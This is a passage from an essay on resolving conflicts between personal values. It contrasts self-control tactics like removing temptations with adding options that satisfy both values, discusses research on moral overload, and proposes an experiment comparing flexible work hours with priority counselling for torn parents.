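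Duckworth still favours changing the situation. In *Willpower Doesn't Work. This Does* (2025), she says that her students always object that this takes willpower too, and she agrees. She answers with a children's story in which Frog and Toad cannot stop eating cookies, so they scatter them for the birds. This takes willpower only once, whereas if they kept the cookies they would have to resist them all afternoon.

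### When the person endorses both values

Frog and Toad have already decided that they want to stop eating, whereas the violinist values both playing and time with her family and has not chosen between them. Locking her violin away every evening would make it easier to be with her children, but it would settle the conflict in their favour. To satisfy both values, she needs a better option, such as the quartet that takes families on tour.

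Some situational strategies do add such an option. One tactic for eating less meat is to bring a meat substitute to a barbecue, which lets a person enjoy the meal and keep to the goal. But Seffen and colleagues grouped this with avoiding difficult situations, so their results don't show whether adding options works better than removing them. May's students had to weigh several things they might care about when choosing between imaginary marriage partners, but they couldn't improve the candidates.

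Two recent experiments on moral overload come closer to the conflicts that Kuran and van den Hoven had in mind. People who faced competing moral demands became more likely to see morality as zero-sum, so that doing more for one cause means doing less for another. They were also less likely to keep helping others. If this holds outside the laboratory, overload may discourage people from looking for an arrangement that satisfies all their values, because they will assume none exists. But the experiments measured the effects of overload, so they don't show which remedy works best.

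Researchers could compare the remedies directly by recruiting parents who feel torn between their work and their children, then randomly assigning some to flexible hours and the others to counselling about their priorities. They would need to ask all the parents at the start how much time at work and at home would be enough. Otherwise, a father who was content after counselling to see his children only at weekends would look just as successful as one whose new hours let him be home for dinner.
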